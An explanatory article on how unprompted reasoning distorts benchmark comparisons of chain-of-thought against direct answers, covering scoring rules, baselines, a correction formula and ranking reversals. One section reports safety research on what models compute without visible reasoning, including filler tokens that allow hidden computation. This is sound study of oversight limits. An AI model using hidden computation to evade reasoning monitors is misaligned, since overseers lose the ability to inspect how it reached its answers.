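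The first row shows how many correct answers a company would get if it asked for bare answers. The models tie there, but Llama's score includes answers it reached by ignoring the instruction. The second row shows how well each model does without written steps. Mistral is far ead there, so the tie in the first row does not mean that the models are equally good at answering directly. The third row shows that both solve nearly all the problems when they write out their working.

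Unprompted reasoning does not explain every ranking, though. Qwen4-Max wrote at length on three-quarters of the mathematics questions, but it was also the most accurate of all 36 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 when the researchers forced the models to answer directly.

### Where extra steps help and where they hurt

Unprompted reasoning changes a model's score by roughly the share of questions it reasons on, times the effect of reasoning on those questions. For Llama on GSM8K, that is 0.41 × 59, or about 24 points. Both numbers vary with the task. On MATH-500, Mistral wrote long replies slightly more often than Llama, and its requested answers scored 5.6 points higher than its forced ones, compared with 2.0 for Llama. On BIG-Bench Hard, Llama wrote long replies to a fifth of the questions but scored 64.4% with both kinds of answer.

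In 2024, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its steps, with direct answers. These papers included 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

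"To CoT or Not to CoT?" found the same pattern in its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but by little or nothing on questions about common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

Sprague and colleagues asked models to answer directly but did not force them to. They checked that the answer came early in the reply on average, but a minority of replies could still have been long. If some models reasoned anyway, the true gains from chain-of-thought in mathematics were larger than the reported ones. When Ariel and colleagues repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought helped symbolic tasks 14.5 points more than language tasks when measured against requested direct answers, and 18.2 points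 more when measured against forced ones.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found a similar split in November 2026. Writing out steps added 76 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 70 for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, and 38 and 30 points on counting objects listed in a sentence. It lowered both models' accuracy on recommending films and on spotting humorous misspellings of names. Jin and colleagues found that models also tend to count objects in an image less accurately when they write out steps.

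Built-in reasoning modes can help outside mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B and Gemini 2.5 on questions about facts scattered through a long text. Turning thinking on improved results by 15.4% on questions that require combining several facts and by 8.0% on questions that require tracking a single count. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain from prompting models to reason step by step on MuSiQue, which also requires combining facts, so results from prompting may not predict how well a trained reasoning mode will do.

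On many other tasks, a model gains little or nothing by reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark of 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit, including simple factual questions. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with thinking on or off, and thinking made Qwen3.6 27B worse at recognising palindromes. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning diagnosis codes to German tumour descriptions. Thinking never improved their accuracy, often lowered it, and took over 100 times as long.

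### When direct answers win

The broadest evidence that reasoning can lower scores comes from tasks in which a model has to work out a rule from examples. A prompt might show that "3 8" becomes "8 3" and "5 1" becomes "1 5", then ask what "4 9" becomes. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of such tasks. Direct answers beat chain-of-thought by an average of 5.1 points, a relative improvement of 20%. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they added more.

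To find out why, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down to one before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this irrelevant text grew longer, so part of the problem seems to be that any added text puts distance between the examples and the answer. But on two datasets, the irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than the models' own reasoning did. The models were also worse at stating the rule than at applying one they were given.

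The difference between the tasks helps to reconcile the two studies. Sprague and colleagues found that written steps mainly help a model carry out a calculation or a chain of deductions. In most mathematics problems the rules are already known, but in pattern tasks the model must first discover the rule, and if it writes down a wrong one, the later steps build on it. Llama reasoned on 41% of GSM8K questions. If a model reasoned on the same share of pattern questions, and steps had the average effect that Zheng and colleagues measured, its score would fall by about two points.

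Zheng and colleagues left models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 out of the main experiment because those models could not answer directly. In a separate test, reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly, and did no better.

A reasoning model now solves nearly all puzzles of at least one kind on which direct answers once had the advantage. One of the nine datasets was ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. In 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 18% for o1-preview, 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o on its semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for that model in July 2026, with reasoning at high effort. Without a direct-answer score for Opus 5, we can't tell how much of this came from the reasoning.

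### How benchmark software collects answers

The program that runs a benchmark helps determine whether a model gets credit for unprompted reasoning. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains how lm-eval, a common open-source program, gets answers from models.

For multiple-choice questions, lm-eval can calculate the probability that the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer, without the model writing anything. If the options for 42 + 79 are 111, 121 and 131, a model that would normally begin its reply with "First" is still scored as if it had directly answered with the number it gives the highest probability. The program also records whether each option matches what the model would have written by always choosing the most likely token, so an evaluator could check how often a model would have begun differently.

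The alternative is free generation, which EleutherAI lists as the default. The model writes until it produces a stop sequence (a string chosen in advance) or reaches a token limit. The prompt may ask for a short answer, but nothing enforces the request. If the stop sequence is a line break, a model that writes its working on the first line and its answer on the second is cut off before it answers.

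An evaluator can switch a multiple-choice task between option scoring and free generation by adding a suffix to the task's name. A model that reasons unprompted gets no benefit from that reasoning under option scoring but may gain a lot under free generation. Two MMLU scores may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model.

When a model writes a free-form reply, the software has to find the answer in the text, often with a pattern-matching rule. The table shows what three possible rules would extract from invented replies to "42 + 79 = ?", with square brackets representing the answer box.

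| Reply | First number | Last number | Number in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 121 | 121 | None |
| 2 and 9 make 11, and 40 and 70 make 110, so the total is [121] | 2 | 121 | 121 |
| [121] because 2 and 9 make 11, and 40 and 70 make 110 | 121 | 110 | 121 |
| 2 and 9 make 11, and 40 and 70 (cut off) | 2 | 70 | None |

The first-number rule penalises a model that reasons before answering, and the last-number rule penalises one that explains its answer afterwards. The box rule avoids both problems, but it marks the bare "121" as wrong, although the model that gave it followed the prompt except for leaving out the box.

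Evaluators need to handle reasoning traces separately from answers. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) announced an option to remove traces before scoring and another to turn thinking on or off in models that support it. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* describes a similar tool that also counts traces. In its example run, 2,860 of 3,672 replies (78%) contained a trace.

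Removing a reasoning trace makes the answer easier to find, but the score still includes any benefit from the reasoning, because the model had already used it to answer. The tool that removes traces looks for the markers around them, so it misses reasoning steps written in the ordinary reply.

NVIDIA's evaluation guide advises turning reasoning off, or limiting it, for tasks that don't need it. Its example setup runs MMLU-Pro with reasoning on and IFEval, a test of following instructions, with reasoning off. A single model's row in a results table can therefore mix scores from both modes.

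### Cut-off and unreadable replies

A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it answers, and Ariel and colleagues counted such replies as wrong. They ran eight models with their reasoning modes on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, then scored the same replies as if the limit had been 3,072, the limit they used when they asked models for chain-of-thought.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
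|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode, limit of 30,720 tokens | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Reasoning mode, cut at 3,072 tokens | 79.9% | 51.7% |
| Requested chain-of-thought, limit of 3,072 tokens | 95.5% | 90.2% |

The shorter limit lowered the reasoning modes' MATH-500 scores by 34 points. Even the longer limit cut off 11% to 13% of replies, and up to 42% for one model. The models with few cut-off replies scored higher on MATH-500 with the reasoning mode than with requested chain-of-thought, so the averages understate the reasoning modes' performance.

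Evaluation tools differ in how they treat unfinished replies. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup*, its tool leaves unfinished reasoning in the reply by default if it finds no end marker. A last-number rule could then take a number from the middle of a calculation as the answer, like the 70 in the table of invented replies. When the server returns the trace separately, an unfinished reply may contain no answer text, which causes errors in some benchmarks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts a task as incorrect if the model produced no complete output for it.

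Formatting can affect a comparison as much as reasoning does. When asked for answers on GSM8K, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B almost never wrote long ones, but it usually left out the answer box.

| Answer and scoring | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.5 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|
| Requested, strict | 54.1% | 11.4% |
| Requested, content | 56.4% | 40.2% |
| Forced, content | 34.5% | 51.2% |
| Chain-of-thought, content | 95.1% | 97.0% |

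Llama leads by 43 points in the first row and 16 in the second. Most of its lead under strict scoring comes from Qwen's missing boxes. The rest disappears when both models have to answer directly, and Llama trails by 17 points. Content scoring credited few wrong answers. Human raters checked 215 replies from GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard that only content scoring had accepted, and judged 98.1% of them correct.

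Forced answers can also be in a format that strict scoring can't read. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ministral 3 8B's forced answers scored 17.8% under strict scoring and 48.5% under content scoring. Like several other models, it often put the option letter in bold, added a backslash, or wrote out the option without its letter.

### Testing models as deployed or under matched conditions

One approach is to test each system as customers would use it, with its default settings and behavior. If a model reasons without being asked and gets more answers right, its users benefit, and an evaluator who prevents this is not testing what customers use. This argument is stronger now that some flagship models no longer let developers turn reasoning off.

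In 2026, ARC Prize had to decide whether models could be compared under different settings. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and OpenAI then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat that score with the company's latest API and two more settings. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepted general-purpose settings that every API customer can use but ruled out software built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers could create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

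The other approach is to match the conditions, so that a difference in scores reflects the models rather than how they were set up. Identical prompts do not guarantee this. In 2024, ARC Prize tested o1-preview with the same prompt it had used for GPT-4o, to measure the model without added optimisation. o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per task and GPT-4o took 0.3, so the two did very different amounts of work. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would also match the computation, for example by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt.

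Supporters of matched testing can also object that a model's score as deployed may not last. A provider can change a default, and rewording one sentence can change how often a model reasons. Publishing the settings and costs partly answers this objection. ARC Prize's leaderboard plots the same model at several reasoning levels against the cost per task, so readers can compare two models at a similar cost. The plot cannot show what a model would score without reasoning.

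In matched testing, forcing an answer can change more than the amount of reasoning. When asked for the answer, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B wrote long responses to only 4% of MATH-500 questions and scored 36.2%. When the researchers started the answer for it, it scored 50.7%. The forced answers had no room for reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the higher score. Ariel and colleagues repeated their main analyses without this model and reached the same conclusions. On BIG-Bench Hard, they also tried a stricter version of forcing that allowed only the listed options, so every answer was readable.

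### Direct answers from frontier models

Safety researchers measure what models can do without written steps because nobody can monitor reasoning that a model does not write down. For *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks as part of a project involving Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They prevented written reasoning with prompts tailored to each benchmark and structured-output constraints, which limit a reply to a set format, such as a single number in a labelled field.

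One measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is how long the task typically takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Some of the human times were measured, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the others. A second measure, which does not use human times, is the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, needed in its shortest successful attempt at a question. GPT-5.5 could directly answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, again with a 50% success rate.

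Ward and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, partly because giving short, immediate answers may be unnatural for reasoning models. Their method would also be hard to apply to some newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, because constraining the visible reply would not stop the model from reasoning beforehand.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Ryan Greenblatt used examples and prefills to get models to answer without written steps. Each prompt included ten example problems, and for Anthropic's models Greenblatt began the reply with "Answer:". Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems this way. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt, it solved 51%, still without writing any steps.

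Repeated dots raised accuracy to 50% and meaningless placeholder text raised it to 51%, so the content of the extra text hardly mattered. The extra text probably helps because the network does some computation for every token it reads, and Opus 4.5 can use part of this to work on the problem. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from such filler, and Wei and colleagues also found no benefit from dots in 2022.

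Forcing the answer therefore prevents written steps but still allows hidden computation, and the amount can depend on the length of the prompt. Two evaluators who both force the answer could get different scores for this reason alone. Written reasoning has a much larger effect, however. Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of the same problems when given 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

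## How unprompted reasoning distorts the measured benefit of chain-of-thought

The chain-of-thought gain is a model's accuracy when it writes out its steps minus its baseline accuracy when it answers directly. If the baseline answers already contain some reasoning, the measured gain understates the benefit. Ariel and colleagues compare this to a product test in which some of the control group also receive the new version.

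The error can be large. When Lei and colleagues prefilled the opening of the answer box for four models, average accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell by 51 points. When they only told the models to answer without reasoning, it fell by 12. Written reasoning therefore seems to help about four times as much when the baseline is the prefilled answer rather than the instruction.

### What published comparisons used as a baseline

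Ariel and colleagues surveyed published claims that a method, such as a prompting technique, helps some models more than others. They found 20 comparisons with a direct-answer baseline, but only four constrained the answer. Three of these ended the prompt with a cue such as "The answer is", and one compared the probabilities of listed options on some tasks. In the other 16, the model could still reason before answering. Six of those asked for the answer alone, four showed examples with answers but no reasoning, and six gave the question or task and let the model reply freely.

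The survey shows that these baselines could contain reasoning, but it doesn't show that all of them did. Models rarely write out steps when the examples they are given contain only answers, and the oldest studies used models that seldom reasoned unprompted. Some of the 20 comparisons also tested methods other than chain-of-thought, such as giving the model a persona.

Asking a model to answer directly can also eliminate nearly all of its reasoning. When Sprague and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for direct answers to GSM8K questions, the answer began 28 characters into the reply, on average. The model scored 37.0%, close to the 34.5% that Ariel and colleagues measured when they forced direct answers and far below the 56.4% they measured when they only requested them. Both groups used the same model and benchmark, so the gap between the two requested scores probably comes from the wording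 of the requests.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, measured the benefit of turning on a model's reasoning mode and checked whether models still reasoned with it off. GPT-5 used reasoning tokens on 18.2% of questions even when they requested no reasoning, so they left the model out of the comparison. Turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their check covered only reasoning-mode tokens, so it would have missed steps written in the ordinary reply. Sonnet 4 wrote fairly long replies to direct prompts in the *Omanic* comparison, and similar replies here could explain part of its small gain.

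### Correcting the gain

Ariel and colleagues derive a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, R its accuracy with requested answers, and w its long-answer share. Suppose that long requested answers are right as often as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as often as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain over requested answers:

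C − R = C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F)

The gain over requested answers is therefore 1 − w times the gain over forced answers. If a model writes at length on half the questions, the measured gain is half the actual benefit, and if it does so on every question, the measured gain is zero no matter how much the steps help.

Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, comes close to that extreme. On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, it gave long replies to 79% of requests for the answer alone. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over requested answers. The observed gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. This gain is small because the model was already writing out steps in most of its replies to answer-only requests, but it could be misread as evidence that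 the model hardly needs written steps for competition mathematics.

The table shows the formula's results for more models. The Qwen4-Max figures use strict scoring and the others use content scoring. All gains are in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | w | Gain over forced answers | Predicted gain over requested answers | Observed gain over requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
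| Qwen4-Max, BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | 41.4% | 60.6 | 35.5 | 38.8 |
| Mistral Large 3, GSM8K | 0.3% | 40.6 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, MATH-500 | 38.5% | 40.4 | 24.8 | 25.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MATH-500 | 31.0% | 59.4 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, GSM8K | 0.3% | 45.8 | 45.7 | 56.8 |

The formula works well for most of these models but is 7 points too low for Ministral and 11 points too low for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B. Unprompted reasoning cannot explain the error for the Qwen model, which almost never wrote at length. Its short answers were less accurate when requested than when forced, which violates the second assumption.

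The first assumption is also only roughly true. Across the panel of 29 open models on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% when forced to answer directly and 46.9% when they used chain-of-thought. Long replies were less accurate than chain-of-thought answers partly because many contain only extra text without real reasoning. Replies in which the judge found real reasoning came within 7.5 points of chain-of-thought on MATH-500 and 5.9 on GSM8K.

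The formula also assumes that written steps help equally on the questions a model answers briefly and those it answers at length. This may not hold, because models write at length somewhat more often on harder questions. Ariel and colleagues tried a version that used only the benefit on questions with short requested answers, and it led to similar choices between models.

### When two models change places

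Unprompted reasoning can change which model appears to benefit more from chain-of-thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 3 tied on GSM8K when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Compared with that baseline, chain-of-thought raised Llama's score by 38.8 points and Mistral's by 40.4. Compared with a baseline where the models were forced to answer directly, it raised Llama's score by 60.6 points and Mistral's by 40.6, so Llama's gain was 20 points larger.

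The reversal depends on the scoring rule. Under strict scoring, Llama's gain over requested answers is still 0.2 points larger than Mistral's. But under either rule, the difference of about 20 points between the two models' gains nearly disappears when requested answers are the baseline.

Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models in the panel in this way. Changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Changing to another randomly chosen prompt template did so in only 4% to 8% of pairs.

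Some reversals matter little because the models' gains are almost equal. But on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines still changed order. Reversals also occurred among the six larger open models, in 9 of 45 comparisons across the three benchmarks. The evidence for large models is weaker, because only 3 of those 9 reversals involved gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines.

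On mathematics, long answers caused most of the reversals. The part of the baseline difference that came from long answers reproduced, on its own, 58 of the 83 reversals on GSM8K and 66 of the 84 on MATH-500. The part from short answers reproduced 12 and 13, respectively. On BIG-Bench Hard under strict scoring, short answers mattered more, because many of them lacked the answer box. With content scoring, long answers alone reproduced 77 of the 85 reversals there.

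The wording of the request also changes the ranking because it changes how often models reason. Rewording that one sentence reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K when the baseline was a requested direct answer, but only 1% when it was a forced one. When the prompt didn't say whether to show working, nearly every model wrote at length, and the two baselines gave opposite orders for 49.8% of pairs. The gain over the supposed direct answer is then almost useless for telling which model benefits more from written steps.

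### Old claims about size, strength and examples

Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 that chain-of-thought helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues retested this in eight series of models, each from one family and generation. The table shows the number of series in which the gain from chain-of-thought rose with model size.

| Benchmark | Over requested answers | Over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
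| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, the claim looks strong with one baseline but no better than chance with the other. On BIG-Bench Hard, it holds in most series with either baseline. Most of the series contain only two models, so these counts are weak evidence about size, but they show that the choice of baseline can easily change the conclusion. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought hurts small models, but with either baseline, the smallest model lost accuracy in at most three of the eight series.

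The choice of baseline more consistently affects how the benefit of chain-of-thought varies with model strength. Ariel and colleagues estimated how the gain from chain-of-thought changes as a model's direct answers become more accurate. On MATH-500, each extra 10 points of direct accuracy came with 10.7 more points of gain over forced answers, but only 0.3 more over requested ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 8.2 and 3.3. On GSM8K, the gain over forced answers rose by 3.4 points and the gain over requested ones fell by 3.2, although neither trend is distinguishable from zero on its own.

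Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself. A model that reasons unprompted scores well on requested answers and has little left to gain, which pulls the trend down. Measuring capability with an independent index avoids this problem. On that index, gains over requested answers still rose less steeply with capability, but the difference was clear only on BIG-Bench Hard. The evidence that requested answers understate the benefit for stronger models is therefore only suggestive on mathematics.

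Meincke, Mollick and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report that chain-of-thought prompts help most when a model does not already reason unprompted. This is probably right, and useful for deciding whether to add such a prompt. But it does not mean that written steps do less for models that reason unprompted, because those models also used steps in the baseline.

On GSM8K, the choice of baseline reversed the effect of showing a model five solved examples with only the final answers. The examples lowered the accuracy of requested answers by an average of 5.67 points but raised the accuracy of forced answers by 2.87. Models that had been working through problems lost accuracy because the examples nearly stopped their unprompted reasoning, while forced answers never included written reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, the examples seemed to raise the accuracy of requested answers by 21.7 points, mostly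 because they taught models to use the answer box. With content scoring, the increase was 1.4 points.

### The cost of choosing by the wrong baseline

These errors matter when someone uses measured gains to decide which models should reason. Suppose a team will ask its models for bare answers and can afford chain-of-thought for only one of two models, A and B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
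| Accuracy, forced answers | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy, chain-of-thought | 80% | 80% |
| Share of requested answers with written steps | 0% | 90% |
| Gain over forced answers | 60 | 70 |
| Gain over requested answers | 60 | 7 |

If the team chooses by the gain over forced direct answers, it picks B and gains only 7 points, because B was already writing out steps for most questions. It would have gained 60 points by picking A.

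Ariel and colleagues measured this loss on their panel by giving chain-of-thought to the one-third of models that seemed to gain most. They chose the models with one set of prompt templates and measured the gain with others. The table shows how many points of gain per chosen model a team loses by using the wrong baseline. The last column gives the gain of the best possible third when the team asks for bare answers.

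| Benchmark | Chosen by forced answers, used with requested ones | Chosen by requested answers, used with forced ones | Gain of the best third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.8 | 2.4–3.0 | 68.9 |
| MATH-500 | 13.1 | 2.4–3.0 | 56.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.0 | 2.4–3.0 | 26.5 |

On mathematics, the serious mistake is to use forced answers as the baseline when users will ask for the answer alone. On MATH-500, this wastes almost a quarter of the available gain. The loss depends on having to ration chain-of-thought, however. When the researchers instead gave it to every model whose gain passed a cutoff of 2, 5 or 10 points, the two baselines led to different decisions for only 3% to 16% of models, and this mistake lost at most 0.6 points per model in the panel.

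A team that has only forced-answer gains can multiply each one by 1 − w before choosing models. This adjustment cut the loss per chosen model, relative to the best possible third, from 9.8 to 2.4 points on GSM8K and from 13.2 to 0.8 points on MATH-500.

If a team does not yet know how it will run its models, it can split its pilot, the small trial it runs before choosing. In the version that Ariel and colleagues tested, every model answers 100 questions with chain-of-thought. The team also collects requested answers to 50 of the questions and forced answers to the other 50, so the pilot needs no more replies than an ordinary one. Under the assumptions of the correction, it measures

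C − (R + F) ÷ 2 = (1 − w/2)(C − F)

For models A and B, this gives 60 and 38.5, so the team picks A. If the team later uses forced answers, A will score 10 points lower than B, but if it uses requested answers, A will score 53 points higher.

The researchers judged each pilot by its loss under whichever way of running the models gave the larger loss. On GSM8K, the split pilot lost 1.83 points per chosen model, compared with 2.78 for the better of the two ordinary pilots. It also did better on the other three benchmarks, although on HotpotQA the loss fell only from 1.92 to 1.74. A team that already knows how it will run its models should simply test them that way.

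### Where the correction fails

HotpotQA was the hardest test of the argument because Ariel and colleagues ran it only after completing the other analyses. The two baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs, but the correction did not help. It left 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it.

There are two likely reasons. Written steps hardly help on HotpotQA, where the median gain was 0.7 points over forced answers and 1.6 over requested ones, so small differences can reorder the models. Length is also a poor sign of reasoning there. The researchers had predicted that replies over 64 tokens would account for at least half of the variation in how far the two baselines differed, but they accounted for only 1% to 2%. The reversals on HotpotQA are therefore poor evidence that unprompted reasoning changes rankings outside mathematics and logic.

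Forced answers are not a neutral standard either, because starting a model's reply for it can change its accuracy in ways unrelated to reasoning, as happened with Qwen3.6 35B-A3B. Excluding this model reduced the loss from choosing by forced answers from 13.1 to 9.6 points but removed few of the reversals, and the two baselines still disagreed on 18% of MATH-500 pairs.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) shows a similar effect. The experimenters read each model's answer from its first token, with and without a fixed phrase at the start of the reply. The phrase improved accuracy for every model and dataset, for example by 5.3 points for Gemma 7B on the reading test RACE. The models wrote no reasoning steps in either condition. The phrase helped because it made an option letter the natural next token. Without it, a model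 may begin with some other word. A forced answer can therefore score higher than a requested one simply because it is easier to extract from the output.

The panel limits how far the results generalize because it consists of open models with at most 35 billion parameters, all tested in English with boxed answers. The larger models and Qwen4-Max gave broadly similar results, but there were only seven of them. The formula also requires forced answers, which evaluators cannot get from some flagship models.

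### What a reasoning prompt still adds

Prompting a model to reason step by step may improve its answers even if it already reasons by default. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They gave each model the question alone, and in a second condition they also began its reply with "Let's think step by step". They also tried 1 to 16 worked examples from the benchmark's training set, and the last column gives the best of these results.

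| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Opening the reply with "Let's think step by step" added only 2.3 points each for Qwen and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, but 14.1 for Llama. An example from the study suggests why. Given only a question about how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, Llama began with "16 liters" and explained afterwards. Its explanation reached the correct answer, 15 litres, but then returned to 16. The added phrase encourages the model to reason before it gives an answer.

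These gains are far smaller than the 70 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 76 for Llama 3.1 8B that Mehrafarin and Konstas found on the same benchmark. Mehrafarin and Konstas estimated the benefit of the steps themselves by comparing replies that contained written steps with replies of about one token. Pushkin and colleagues measured only the benefit of the extra phrase, because the replies they started from usually contained steps already.

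Worked examples lowered the accuracy of Mathstral and Qwen. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. When they used each model's own solutions as examples, most of the loss disappeared for Mathstral, and Qwen did slightly better than with the question alone. They therefore recommend testing strong models with only the question. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model solves problems, but it is the wrong baseline for measuring the benefit of written reasoning.

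In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) told a wider range of models to reason step by step and reached a similar conclusion. Worked examples rarely improved the accuracy of strong models such as Qwen2.5 72B, and replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. But the examples did help older models such as Llama 2 7B, just as worked examples had helped the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2022.

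Pushkin and colleagues expect that phrases like "Let's think step by step" will eventually do more harm than good, but the phrase helped all three models they tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Preet and colleagues provide some evidence that the benefit disappears when a model already reasons, at least on multiple-choice questions. A step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points for eight models that ran without a reasoning mode. For four models that were already reasoning, it changed average accuracy by no more than about half a point.
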